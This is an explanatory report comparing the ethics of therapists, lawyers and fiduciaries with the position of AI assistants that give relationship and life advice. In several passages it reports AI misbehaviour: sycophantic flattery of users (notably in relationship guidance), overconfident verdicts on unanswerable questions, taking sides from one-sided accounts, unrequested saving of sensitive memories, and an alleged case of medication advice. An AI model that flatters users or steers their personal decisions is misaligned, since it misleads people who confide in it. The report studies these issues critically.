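# Professional ethics for one-sided psychological insight, and what it offers as a model for AI

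## What do therapists, doctors, lawyers and teachers have in common with AI assistants?

Professional ethics is the set of rules for how people with specialised training treat those who depend on it. Therapists, doctors, lawyers and teachers learn a great deal about the people they serve, who learn very little about them. This imbalance gives the professional power, and each profession has rules against abusing it. People now confide many of the same things to conversational AI systems. These include AI assistants, which are general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and AI companions, which companies design, or people mainly use, for an ongoing personal relationship. No AI system belongs to a profession, but the professions' rules may still fit these systems, wholly or in part, depending on what the rules are for.

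A man whose marriage is failing sees a therapist. Over two months of weekly sessions, she learns how he and his wife fight, that he has thought of leaving, that his own father left, and, from his pauses and changes of subject, a few things he did not mean to tell her. He learns her name, her fee, that she is licensed by the state, and whatever she chooses to mention about herself. Alotaibi and Alotaibi (2026), in *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia*, call this asymmetrical disclosure: clients confide, while therapists share selectively and strategically. Treatment requires it, because an hour spent on the therapist's marriage would do little to help him. With what she knows, she could help him work out what he wants. She could also keep him in treatment longer than he needs, steer him towards divorce because she wishes she had divorced, tell his story at dinner,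 or start an affair with him.

At one in the morning, after another quarrel with his wife, he also tells an AI assistant. Daily Maverick's *Why people are turning to AI for relationship advice* (2026) explains the habit in roughly these terms, that the alternatives at that hour cost money, need long explanations or risk somebody's judgment. He pastes in his wife's messages and asks what she meant. If he has left memory on, the assistant can also draw on last week's conversation. A writer in Marie Claire UK's *AI Knows All Our Relationship Problems* describes an assistant that brings up what she told it the week before and asks how she is feeling. He learns the product's name, but not how the company trained it or what the company will do with his words. Nobody will gossip about him, but the answers can push him towards his wife or away from her, and the company can store what he typed, train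 later models on it, or tune the product so that he comes back more often.

Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me* describes a man, called Ben in the article, who discussed his doubts about his girlfriend, Lindsey Hall, with ChatGPT in a conversation that lasted nearly two months. Hall found the conversation by accident. She remembers one reply advising him to consider ending the relationship, and the couple broke up a few months later. Her account leaves open whether ChatGPT changed his mind or he was already reaching that decision on his own.

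Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how common such conversations are. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave the New York Times an internal document that puts requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those were about conflicts with other people, or some 7% of all conversations. Anthropic's published figures are much lower. About 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, which is under 1% of the total, according to University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. The companies have different users and may well have defined the category differently, and OpenAI has not published its document. A YouGov survey from July 2026 is more directly relevant. It found that 13% of American adults, and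 23% of those under 30, had told a chatbot a secret or problem that they had told no human, according to News Anyway's *AI Chatbot Relationship Advice Is Reshaping Intimacy, Experts Warn* (2026).

### Two asymmetries

Two things are going on in the therapist's office, and people often run them together.

A therapist knows her client far better than he knows her. This is an asymmetry of insight, in which one party understands the other's mind much better than the other understands theirs. It would exist even if the client already knew everything the therapist knew about him.

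A therapist may also see things about her client that he does not, for instance that he picks a fight before every visit from his mother. This superior insight is a difference between what she knows about him and what he knows about himself, so it would exist even if she had told him her whole life story.

A professional can have superior insight into a person with little one-sided knowledge of that person's life, or the reverse. An emergency doctor who has just met a patient can see a stroke coming that the patient cannot. A lawyer may know all of a client's secrets, but the client knows them better, and the lawyer adds only her knowledge of the law. A teacher often has both advantages. He may notice that a girl struggles to read because of her eyesight, while she knows him mainly as her teacher. The legal scholar Claudia Haupt (2019), in *Artificial Professional Advice*, puts an asymmetry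 of knowledge at the centre of all professional relationships, but she means expertise, such as the medical knowledge that a doctor has and a patient lacks. Expertise becomes superior insight when a practitioner applies it to what a particular person has confided.

*The fiduciary relationship*, a textbook treatment of professional ethics, argues that a professional can know a client's interests better than the client does. Its reasoning is that people's tastes differ but are not random, so a good friend who warns you off a film is usually right, and a trained practitioner can do the same on more serious matters. The textbook also considers the objection that distinguishing what a client needs from what he merely wants requires a value judgment, and that no licence qualifies anyone to decide how other people should live. This objection is stronger than the textbook's reply allows. A therapist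 can see that a client's quarrels follow a pattern, but whether he would be better off married is a question of value. South Carolina LLR's *Code of Ethics for Marriage and Family Therapists*, a state regulation, requires therapists to clearly advise clients that a decision about marital status is the client's own.

An AI assistant hears a user's confidences and gives few in return, so the user is exposed much as a client is. Whether it also has superior insight is a question for evidence about what such systems can infer, but it can certainly sound as if it does. OpenAI's staff, in the document that Infobae describes, found ChatGPT giving firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again, and starting its analysis before it had enough context. Anthropic's researchers found Claude reading romantic intent into friendly exchanges and blaming the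 partner based only on the user's account, according to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*. A client who believes an adviser has insight will defer to it whether or not the insight is real, so false insight needs a rule as much as real insight does.

The distinction matters because the dangers differ. A practitioner who knows a client well could gossip about, manipulate or seduce them, and confidentiality protects against some of these. But confidentiality does not stop a practitioner who has more insight than the client from taking over the client's decisions.

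### Why the market protects so little

Someone who buys shoes can compare several pairs, haggle a little, and shop elsewhere next time if the shoes leak. Why not rely on the same market pressure to discipline confidants?

Comparison requires a buyer who can judge what he is getting. Economists speak of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, and advice about one's own life is a good example: the husband will never see how the marriage would have gone under other advice. *The fiduciary relationship* gives the case of a couple who want a financial adviser for their retirement and ask their friends to recommend one. They do not know to ask whether the adviser must put their interests first, and an adviser who earns commissions may sell them a product that serves them worse. (The textbook reckons that about 90% of American financial advisers work under such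 a lower standard. That is too bleak as a picture of current law, since brokers who make recommendations to retail customers have had to meet a best-interest standard since 2020, but the couple's ignorance is real enough.)

The husband can put the same question to three AI assistants in ten minutes for free, which nobody can do with therapists. But he will compare how the answers feel. News Anyway describes a study in *Science* in which 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and in which a single flattering exchange left people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about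 relationships. Competition will not remove sycophantic answers if customers are pleased with them.

Bargaining does not protect people any better. A client in distress is in no state to negotiate, and he cannot ask for a safeguard against a danger he has not thought of. The user of an AI assistant has nobody to negotiate with, so he must either accept the company's terms or not use the assistant.

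A client can leave his therapist, but unlike a customer who walks out of a shoe shop, he remains at risk because he cannot take back what he told her. He also has to start again with a stranger, and he may have grown attached to his therapist, partly through transference, the redirection onto a practitioner of feelings formed in earlier relationships. Leaving an AI assistant is easier, since it takes one click and another assistant is free. But the user still loses the accumulated history, and what he has already typed stays with the company.

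### Three kinds of rule

Since the client cannot check the practitioner, he has to trust her, and the professions have built rules to make that trust reasonable.

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another's interest and whom the law holds to stricter duties than an ordinary party to a contract. Haupt identifies the core duties as loyalty, which means putting the client's interest first, and care, which means being competent and diligent. A therapist who finds reasons to continue unnecessary sessions for six more months is disloyal, even if the client enjoys them.

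Boundary rules keep the professional relationship from turning into another kind, such as a sexual, social or business one, and they apply before any harm occurs. A therapist who lends her client money has blurred a boundary even if no one has suffered yet, because a creditor cannot listen as a therapist should. Rules that apply this early also cover harmless conduct. Alotaibi and Alotaibi therefore distinguish boundary crossings, which are limited departures for the client's benefit (such as attending a culturally important event, in exceptional cases), from boundary violations, which serve the therapist or harm the client. *Detrimental therapist-client relationships* (2005), a critique of an earlier code for marriage therapists, goes further and proposes dropping the term "dual" roles and asking instead whether an interaction is detrimental or potentially beneficial.

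Some rules for therapists ban exploitation directly. South Carolina's therapists "shall not exploit the trust and dependency of clients", nor use the professional relationship to further their own interests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 68* contains a similar ban and bases it on the influential position therapists may have, which they must recognise. Boundary rules don't fully cover exploitation, because a therapist can avoid mixing roles, never meet her client outside the office, and still cultivate his helplessness so that he goes on paying. Alotaibi and Alotaibi would count some of that as a boundary violation too, so the categories overlap. The American Psychological Association's code nevertheless has separate standards for multiple relationships, conflicts of interest and exploitative relationships, according to the list of standards at DC Health, the District of Columbia's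 health department.

### Codes, licensing boards and courts

Rules of all three kinds come from several sources, and the source matters. A profession writes its own code of ethics. The American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's revised code took effect on 1 January 2026. It distinguishes core values, which are aspirations, from the ethical standards its ethics committee uses to judge complaints (AAMFT, 2026). The code binds members and applicants for membership. Resigning during an investigation does not end it, but the committee has no authority over therapists who have never joined or applied.

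A licensing board acts for the state and can stop a person from practising. South Carolina LLR's *Code of Ethics* notice to licensed marriage therapists says that the board consults the professional association's code to resolve ambiguities, but that the board's own rules prevail in any conflict. The association requires its members to meet its standard wherever that is higher than the law's, so an act can break the association's code without breaking the board's rules. For example, South Carolina forbids sexual relations with a former client for at least two years after therapy ends. An association that banned them permanently could still discipline a member in the third year, after the board's time limit had run out. Boards also take over work that they once left to associations. The Psychology Board of Australia introduced its own code of conduct on 1 December 2025 because it had concluded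 that this would make regulation more effective and consistent, as HPCA's *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026) explains.

Courts get involved only after harm has occurred. A patient who sues for malpractice asks a judge or jury to compare the advice with what the profession customarily does, and Haupt notes that the American constitutional right to free speech is no defence for advice outside the range the profession accepts. Plaintiffs can also invoke a professional rule against a defendant it was never written for. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, say that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for cutting down her medication. In a suit described in Antena 3's *ChatGPT a sfătuit o tânără cu epilepsie să renunțe la medicamente*, they accuse OpenAI of letting ChatGPT practise medicine without a licence. The claim is an allegation, and a licensing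 rule fits it poorly because no board could have examined ChatGPT and struck it off.

Haupt expected systems that advise patients directly to strain existing law the most. She thought the law could handle most medical software because a doctor still stood between the program and the patient, and she stipulated in 2019 that AI would not entirely replace human doctors "for now". The husband's conversation at one in the morning involves no practitioner, so it includes no one who is subject to the professional code or the board's licensing.

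### Three questions for every norm

Replacing "therapist" with "AI" in a professional rule is therefore not enough. This report sorts the rules by asking three questions: what harm does the rule prevent, by what mechanism, and who enforces it? The questions are this report's own, and no court or profession uses them as a test. A rule transfers to AI only if the harm is present and something can supply both the mechanism and the enforcement.

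Asking what harm a rule is meant to prevent can show that it is relevant to AI even when its wording doesn't apply. South Carolina, for example, forbids therapists to barter their services. An AI assistant has no use for a client's goods, so the rule read literally doesn't carry over. But if its purpose is to stop practitioners from taking payment in a form whose value the client can't judge, it applies fairly directly to a free service that retains what its users confide.

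The rule that marital status is the client's decision is a fuller test of the comparison. It is meant to prevent someone with borrowed authority, who has heard only one side of the story, from making another person's choice for them. Ben's conversation is an example of this harm, if Hall remembers it correctly, and the companies' own findings suggest that it was not an isolated case.

A therapist relies on her training and on the plain statement that the rule obliges her to make. A developer can train a model towards similar restraint. In CNN's *Her boyfriend is addicted to AI, and it's ruining their relationship*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT "should help users make their own decisions". Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.7 model had half the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance that Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic did the measuring itself, and a model that flatters less might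 still tell a man to leave his wife, but the result suggests that training can provide some of the restraint.

AI assistants differ from these professions in how their rules are enforced. Haupt quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo's remark that ethics "lacks a hard enforcement mechanism" and replies that the established professions do have one. A therapist who tells her client to get divorced is accountable to a board. OpenAI's sentence about users' own decisions is much like South Carolina's, but a user who thinks ChatGPT has ignored it has no board to complain to, though he can write to the company or find a lawyer.

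## How well do AI systems understand their users?

The comparison with therapists assumes that an AI assistant knows a good deal about its user. This is clearly true in part, because the husband who writes to it at one in the morning describes his marriage in detail. It is harder to tell whether the assistant also notices things about him that he has missed, as a good therapist might, and experiments have produced conflicting results.

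### Where the knowledge comes from

Users themselves supply most of the information that AI systems have about them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research. About 21% contained personal health information, and 3.6% posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because they combined a stigmatised condition with a precise location. A language model labelled the conversations, so these figures are approximate. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), the products' apparent empathy and humanlike cues make people more willing to share, and small signals add up over many turns until a model could infer things the user never meant to reveal.

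*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of inference with an imaginary user, Alice, who wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but her request contains clues to all three, and a model can combine them with what it learned about workplaces from its training text. The researchers distinguish inference from memory, which consists of facts the system has extracted from a user's messages and stored.

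ChatGPT saves most of its memories about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users in the United States and Europe. Users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. About 52% of all entries contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive facts unless the user asks, yet it had saved health information about 35% of the participants. Zaman and Hoque also found that over 95% of entries were unprompted. Both teams identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this", which would miss oddly worded requests, though hardly enough to change the result. Both also studied an older version of the feature, which saved separate entries. OpenAI has announced a newer version, called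 "dreaming", that works in the background to build a profile of the user from many conversations, so the older entries probably understate what ChatGPT now retains.

The company can also look across all its users, which no therapist can do. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) describes how this can be done on a small scale, with software that sorts thousands of donated conversations by topic and by what the user wants, and a second program that groups similar conversations without a list of topics. A company that did this with everyone's chats could learn, for instance, what people tend to ask about in the months before they leave a marriage. This knowledge is about people in general, and it becomes insight into the husband only if the company builds a product that applies it to him.

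### How accurate are the inferences?

In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave an early demonstration that language models could infer sensitive personal attributes from people's writing. In later experiments, accuracy depended on the attribute, according to a review in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026). Some of those experiments used posts by synthetic users instead of real people's conversations.

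Monteiro and colleagues built software that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of these inferences. Half had caught the user's eye, and the other half were those the software had rated most sensitive. The users judged 77% accurate. One said "Oh, my God, it knows" on reading that she might be socially isolated. Another compared the result to a journal and said it brought out patterns the user would not have seen in the chat logs.

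Users' own ratings are weak evidence of superior insight, because people readily accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anybody as accurate portraits of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. A stricter test would include some inferences from a stranger's chats and check whether users rated those lower. The ratings also apply to the researchers' software rather than to ChatGPT itself, which may infer more or less.

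Researchers can test how well a model judges personality by comparing its scores with those from a questionnaire. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and researchers report the match as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model held a guided conversation with each participant, and its scores correlated with those from a standard questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the trait. Squaring those figures shows that the two methods share roughly 14% to 34% of the variation between people.

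Other results are much worse. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three models transcripts of interviews with 555 American adults about recent events in their lives. The models' personality ratings had a correlation of 0.27 at best with the participants' own answers, which accounts for about 7% of the variance. Agreement on whether someone was low, moderate or high on a trait was barely better than chance. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025) also found generally weak correlations for two OpenAI models, which underestimated extraversion and neuroticism.

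Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. In the guided conversation the model could ask follow-up questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues' models were limited to what the interviewer had asked. Their personality measure was also rough, with only ten questions for five traits, and newer models may do better than theirs, which are now over a year old. But the husband's late-night chat is not a guided personality interview either. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), which infers profiles from ordinary chatbot logs, warns that these profiles can be inaccurate and that nobody should rely on them for an individual user.

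The warning matters less to advertisers than to anyone judging an individual. A correlation of 0.4 is a poor basis for telling one person what they are like, but it is valuable to an advertiser, who profits if slightly more of a million people respond.

Models also invent details about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 made-up people and asked for things like a dating profile, a birthday present idea or a guess at what stressed the person most. A separate model judged the results, and a human annotator checked a sample of its judgments. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were stereotypes or had no basis in the facts. For example, given a software engineer who climbed rocks and owned a cat, a model might add that the person lived in a minimalist flat and liked indie rock.

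Some of these tasks could hardly be done without inventing something, since nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts. The rate was 59% for that task and 27% for choosing a present, so the overall figure is not an error rate for everyday use. Dash and colleagues reported a more favourable finding, judging 84% of ChatGPT's memory entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The two results are compatible, because a system can accurately record what it is told and still make mistakes when it builds on that record.

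The asymmetry of insight is real where it comes from users disclosing information about themselves while assistants don't. The evidence that assistants know people better than people know themselves is much weaker.

### Predicting, influencing and understanding

A system could predict from the husband's wording that he will separate within a year, or influence him to separate, without understanding him in the way a therapist needs to. She has to understand why he acts as he does, well enough to notice when he departs from the usual pattern and to change her mind when he says something that does not fit.

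Persuasion experiments show how much AI systems can influence people without this kind of understanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In most of the experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

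Personal knowledge of the listener does not seem to explain the AI's advantage in persuasion. The persuaders and listeners were strangers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. The AI stood out for its volume, writing 294 words per message against the debaters' 54 and making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

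Listeners also rated the slower, terser AI about 7 points lower on how well they felt it understood them, though it had at least as much information about them as the fast one. A user's sense of being understood is therefore poor evidence that an AI understands them.

The experiments did not vary how much the persuader knew about the listener, so they cannot rule out that personal knowledge helps. Studies that did vary this have reached different results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group that found only small gains from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. An AI companion with a year of shared history may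 be more like a friend than a fundraiser in this way, but their experiments cannot show whether it is. They also cannot show the effect of daily conversation, because listeners usually had only one short chat on each topic. Among listeners the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A rule of professional ethics that applied only to advisers with deep insight into their clients would not cover an AI system that changes people's minds by making many plausible claims.

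### What users know in return

A client may know almost nothing about his therapist's life, but he knows what a therapist is for, who pays her and roughly what she writes down. Users of AI assistants are often wrong about what the assistant is for, who pays for it and what it records.

Citing earlier research, Zaman and Hoque report that most users believe a sensitive disclosure stays within the chat where they made it. When memory is on, it may carry over to other chats. Even experienced users underestimate what a model can infer. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average, yet 15 of the 18 voiced concern about how the system could have arrived at some piece of information. ChatGPT lets people read and delete its saved memories, but an inference a model makes while composing an answer may not appear among them.

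The same participants were more comfortable with the AI platform using these inferences (3.75 on a five-point scale) than with advertisers using them (2.58). One reasoned that they had accepted a loss of privacy in exchange for help with emails. The two uses are not fully separate, since OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the context of a conversation. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that an assistant could favour an advertiser over its user without the user knowing, and that such conflicts are likely where people do not know what the system is built to reward. His argument is about incentives, and he does not measure how many people misunderstand them.

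*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) examined how people react when they learn about a chatbot's goals and what it has recorded about them. For a month, 22 adults chatted with Day, an AI companion that had a goal for each conversation and kept a profile of the user. The researchers then revealed the goals and profiles. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Because the researchers had hidden the goals themselves, the study cannot show how many users of commercial products are unaware of such goals. But it shows that learning a chatbot's goals can change what a conversation means to someone, which is a reason to tell people beforehand.

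Yun and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Someone who believes this may wonder about the assistant's motives when it would be more useful to consider those of the company behind it.

### Why a confident mistake is dangerous

Users may not notice when an assistant misreads them, and so may keep listening to it. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants gave the chat-based profile and the questionnaire the same average rating for accuracy, 4 out of 5, even though the two differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion.

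Asking the model again does not help much either. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, it produced much the same scores each time, so a user who repeated the question might mistake a consistent answer for a confirmed one. Asking the model to check itself is also unreliable. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, one small model classed 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the independent judge put the figure at 49%.

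Memory can then preserve the mistake. Monteiro and colleagues describe a participant who pasted in a job advertisement, and the researchers' software recorded a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another participant found a one-time request listed as a habit. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. Some evidence also suggests that models rarely revise such conclusions. In a trial by Sun and colleagues, the models that accumulated inferences fastest removed at most 5% of them, but the trial covered only two made-up people and the instructions told the models to keep the inferences they already had.

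Suppose the husband mentions that he once shouted at his wife, and the assistant records that he has a problem with anger. In the spring he asks whether her latest complaint about him is fair. The assistant answers on the assumption that he has an anger problem, and he takes the answer as confirmation from something that has known him for months. A therapist could make the same mistake, but she would probably tell him what she thought sooner or later, and he could explain that it happened once.

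## What does a fiduciary owe, and how do lawyers' rules spell it out?

A therapist who wrongly decides that the husband has an anger problem may still be doing her best for him. Fiduciary law mainly covers advisers who may not be doing their best for a client because they stand to gain from something else. Lawyers have written unusually detailed rules about their own advantage over clients, which show what fiduciary law requires in practice.

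### When is someone a fiduciary?

Some people are fiduciaries because of the position they hold. Trustees, who manage property for somebody else's benefit, take on fiduciary duties when they accept the job, as lawyers do when they accept a client. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, also list company directors, agents and doctors, though courts in some countries are reluctant to treat doctors as fiduciaries.

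Other people become fiduciaries because of what they do. Suppose a retired accountant tells her elderly neighbour to let her handle his savings, and he hands over his passwords and stops reading his bank statements. She can now decide what to do with his money without asking him. Under the test in Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), she is a fiduciary if she has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in his interest, and he reasonably relies on that. Benthall and Shekman add that courts may look at whether someone cultivated trust, claimed expertise and gave advice to a person who trusted them completely.

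Discretion alone does not create a fiduciary duty. An employer has considerable discretion over its employees' pay and hours, but it has not undertaken to put their interests before its own. Lange notes that the law typically enforces these undertakings even where a contract disclaims them. He is interested in whether AI developers give such an undertaking through the way they design their assistants.

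### Four duties, or two

Lange counts four duties. Suppose the husband has decided to divorce and hires a lawyer. Loyalty forbids her to drag out the negotiations to bill more hours. Care requires her to find out what his pension is worth before she advises him to trade it for the house. Good faith requires her to use her authority for the purpose for which he gave it, so she may not accept a poor settlement because she wants to go on holiday. Candour requires her to tell him what he needs to know to protect his interests, for example that his wife's law firm has offered her a job. The duty of candour lasts throughout the case, because the job offer may come months after he hired her.

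Some scholars count fewer duties, treating good faith as part of loyalty, or candour as a way of carrying out the other duties. Benthall and Shekman describe American law as having two primary duties, loyalty and care, from which courts derive narrower ones for each field, such as a trustee's duty not to mix the trust's property with her own. The count makes little practical difference, as Lange himself says, because the lawyer who settles early for the sake of her holiday has done wrong under either scheme.

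A larger difference concerns who decides. In *The fiduciary relationship*, the professional advises and the client decides, which the textbook contrasts with paternalism. That describes a lawyer well enough, but a trustee, the law's standard example of a fiduciary, usually makes the decisions herself. The legal duties therefore protect people from a fiduciary's self-interest without guaranteeing them the right to decide.

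### A profitable breach

Suppose a trustee looks after £500,000 for two brothers. She also owns a third of a hotel that has a leaking roof and no money to repair it. She honestly thinks the hotel is a good investment, and she puts £100,000 of the brothers' money into it. The hotel repairs the roof and does well. Three years later, the brothers' stake is worth £150,000 and her own shares have gained £40,000.

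She has still breached her duty of loyalty. Lange uses a similar case to show that the wrong lies in the basis of the decision, not its result. She chose for the brothers while she stood to gain. The investment's success doesn't prove it was the best choice for them, since another might have earned more, or as much with less risk. Only the trustee knows why she passed over the alternatives, and even she may not know how far the leaking roof influenced her. If the law objected only to losses, she could gamble with the brothers' money and keep her own gain whenever the gamble paid off.

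She would usually have to give up the profit. Middleton and Graves (2025) explain in *No Causation Defence for Self-Interested Fiduciaries* that English law treats what a fiduciary makes in her role as if it belonged to the person she serves, called the principal. The brothers would receive her £40,000 on top of the £50,000 they have already gained. Courts accept this windfall because they aim to deter trustees from taking such profits. She could have kept the money if she had told the brothers everything beforehand and they had agreed.

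The UK Supreme Court reconsidered this rule in March 2025, in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*. The defendants owed fiduciary duties to a business that recovers people's assets. While still in their posts, they lined up for themselves the job of recovering a dead Georgian billionaire's assets for his family, then resigned and did the work. The trial judge ordered them to hand over their profits, less an allowance of 25%. That left $134 million to pay, according to Taylor Wessing's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). On appeal, the defendants argued that a fiduciary should keep any profit he would have made without breaching his duty. All seven judges dismissed the appeal.

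*Accounting for Profits* (2025), a case note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, defends the strict approach because it encourages fiduciaries to disclose their plans and ask for consent. The principal, who often knows much less than the fiduciary, would also struggle to disprove a claim about what might have happened. In the case itself, Lord Briggs and the majority thought it was enough that the profit arose within the scope of the fiduciary relationship. Lord Leggatt wanted to ask whether the defendants would have made the profit but for the breach, though they would have lost on that test too.

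The rule is harshest on fiduciaries who acted honestly. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used what they had learned while acting for the trust to buy shares in a company for themselves. They risked their own money, and the trust also profited because it held shares in the same company. They still had to give up their profit, apart from a generous payment for their work. *Rukhadze* did not overturn that decision.

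Such payments soften the rule, but nobody has explained clearly when a court should grant them. Lord Briggs thought the uncertainty would help deter fiduciaries, an argument the *Accounting for Profits* note finds unconvincing. Lord Burrows would not ordinarily give an allowance to someone who had deliberately breached the duty.

Having to give up the profit is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. If the trustee thinks she has an even chance of not being caught, she can still expect to gain £20,000 on average, because a court would take back only what she made. She may lose her reputation too, but the weak deterrent is still a good reason to deal with conflicts before anyone profits from them.

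### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

Lange describes three responses to a conflict of interest, to be tried in order. A fiduciary must first eliminate the conflict if she can. The trustee would have to sell her shares in the hotel before considering it as an investment. If she cannot sell, she must neutralise the conflict so that it does not affect the decision, perhaps by leaving the choice to an independent co-trustee. If that is impossible too, she must drop the hotel as an option, and the brothers' money goes elsewhere.

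The order matters because neutralising a conflict doesn't remove the temptation. The trustee still owns a third of the hotel, and the co-trustee may be a friend who knows what she wants.

Lawyers follow a similar order. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), a lawyer who discovers a conflict before taking on a client must decline the work, and one who discovers it later must ordinarily withdraw. In either case, the client may instead give informed consent to the conflict. Much of the detail in the rules is about when that consent should count.

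### The Model Rules

The American Bar Association, the national association of lawyers, adopted its Model Rules of Professional Conduct in 1983. States adopt their own versions, usually through their highest courts, and only the state can take away a lawyer's licence. Six of the rules directly concern a lawyer's advantage over a client.

| Rule | Subject | Effect of the client's informed consent |
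|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Conflicts of interest | Usually permits the work, within limits |
| 1.8(a) | Business dealings with a client | Necessary but not sufficient: the terms must also be fair |
| 1.8(b) | Using a client's information to the client's disadvantage | Permits the use |
| 1.8(c) | Asking for a substantial gift, or drafting a document that makes one | None; the only exception is for relatives |
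| 1.8(j) | Sexual relations with a client | None; the only exception is for a relationship that already existed |
| 2.1 | Independent judgment and candid advice | The rule makes no provision for waiver |

Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, the general rule on conflicts, a lawyer has a conflict if there is "a significant risk" that her other responsibilities or personal interests will materially limit her work for the client. The client need not have been harmed, though Missouri's comments add that a mere possibility of harm is not enough. The job offer from the wife's law firm could well create a conflict, since the husband's lawyer might hesitate to oppose people she hopes to work with.

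The husband can agree to keep her as his lawyer, but she must first reasonably believe that she can still represent him competently and diligently. According to an ethics committee's comment in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7. Conflicts of Interest*, a lawyer must make this judgment before asking for consent, and a court may review it later. Clients can't consent to some conflicts. For example, one lawyer can't represent both the husband and the wife against each other in court, even if they both want to save money.

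Consent also has to be informed, so the husband must know how the job offer could hurt his case. His consent must be confirmed in writing, partly to show him that the decision is serious, and he can withdraw it later. According to Missouri's comments, a general, open-ended consent to future conflicts is ordinarily ineffective, because the client is unlikely to have understood the risks. By that standard, few people who click "I agree" on a website's terms have given informed consent.

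### Deals, secrets and affairs

Rule 1.7 already covers personal interests, but some situations have further rules. Stevens, who answers ethics questions from lawyers in Oklahoma, explains in *ORPC 1.8 Current Clients* that these situations are especially open to overreaching, which means a lawyer taking unfair advantage. He finds that most lawyers avoid them even where the rules would let them proceed.

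Suppose the husband mentions that he will have to sell his lake cabin to raise cash for the divorce. His lawyer would like to buy it, and she knows how desperate he is. Rule 1.8(a) allows the sale only if the terms are fair and she has set them out in writing that he can understand. She must also advise him in writing to consult another lawyer, give him time to do so, and get his signed consent. His consent does not make an unfair price acceptable. The rule applies even though he hired her only for the divorce. *1.8:220 Business Transactions with Clients* cites a 1985 Arizona case, *In re Neville*, for the point that the rule reaches beyond the matter the lawyer is handling.

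If the husband sells cars for a living, though, she may buy one from him on his usual terms without these formalities. The rule restricts her only where her position gives her an advantage, and the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, the official comment on Rule 1.8, explains that a lawyer has no advantage over a client in an ordinary purchase of something the client sells to everyone.

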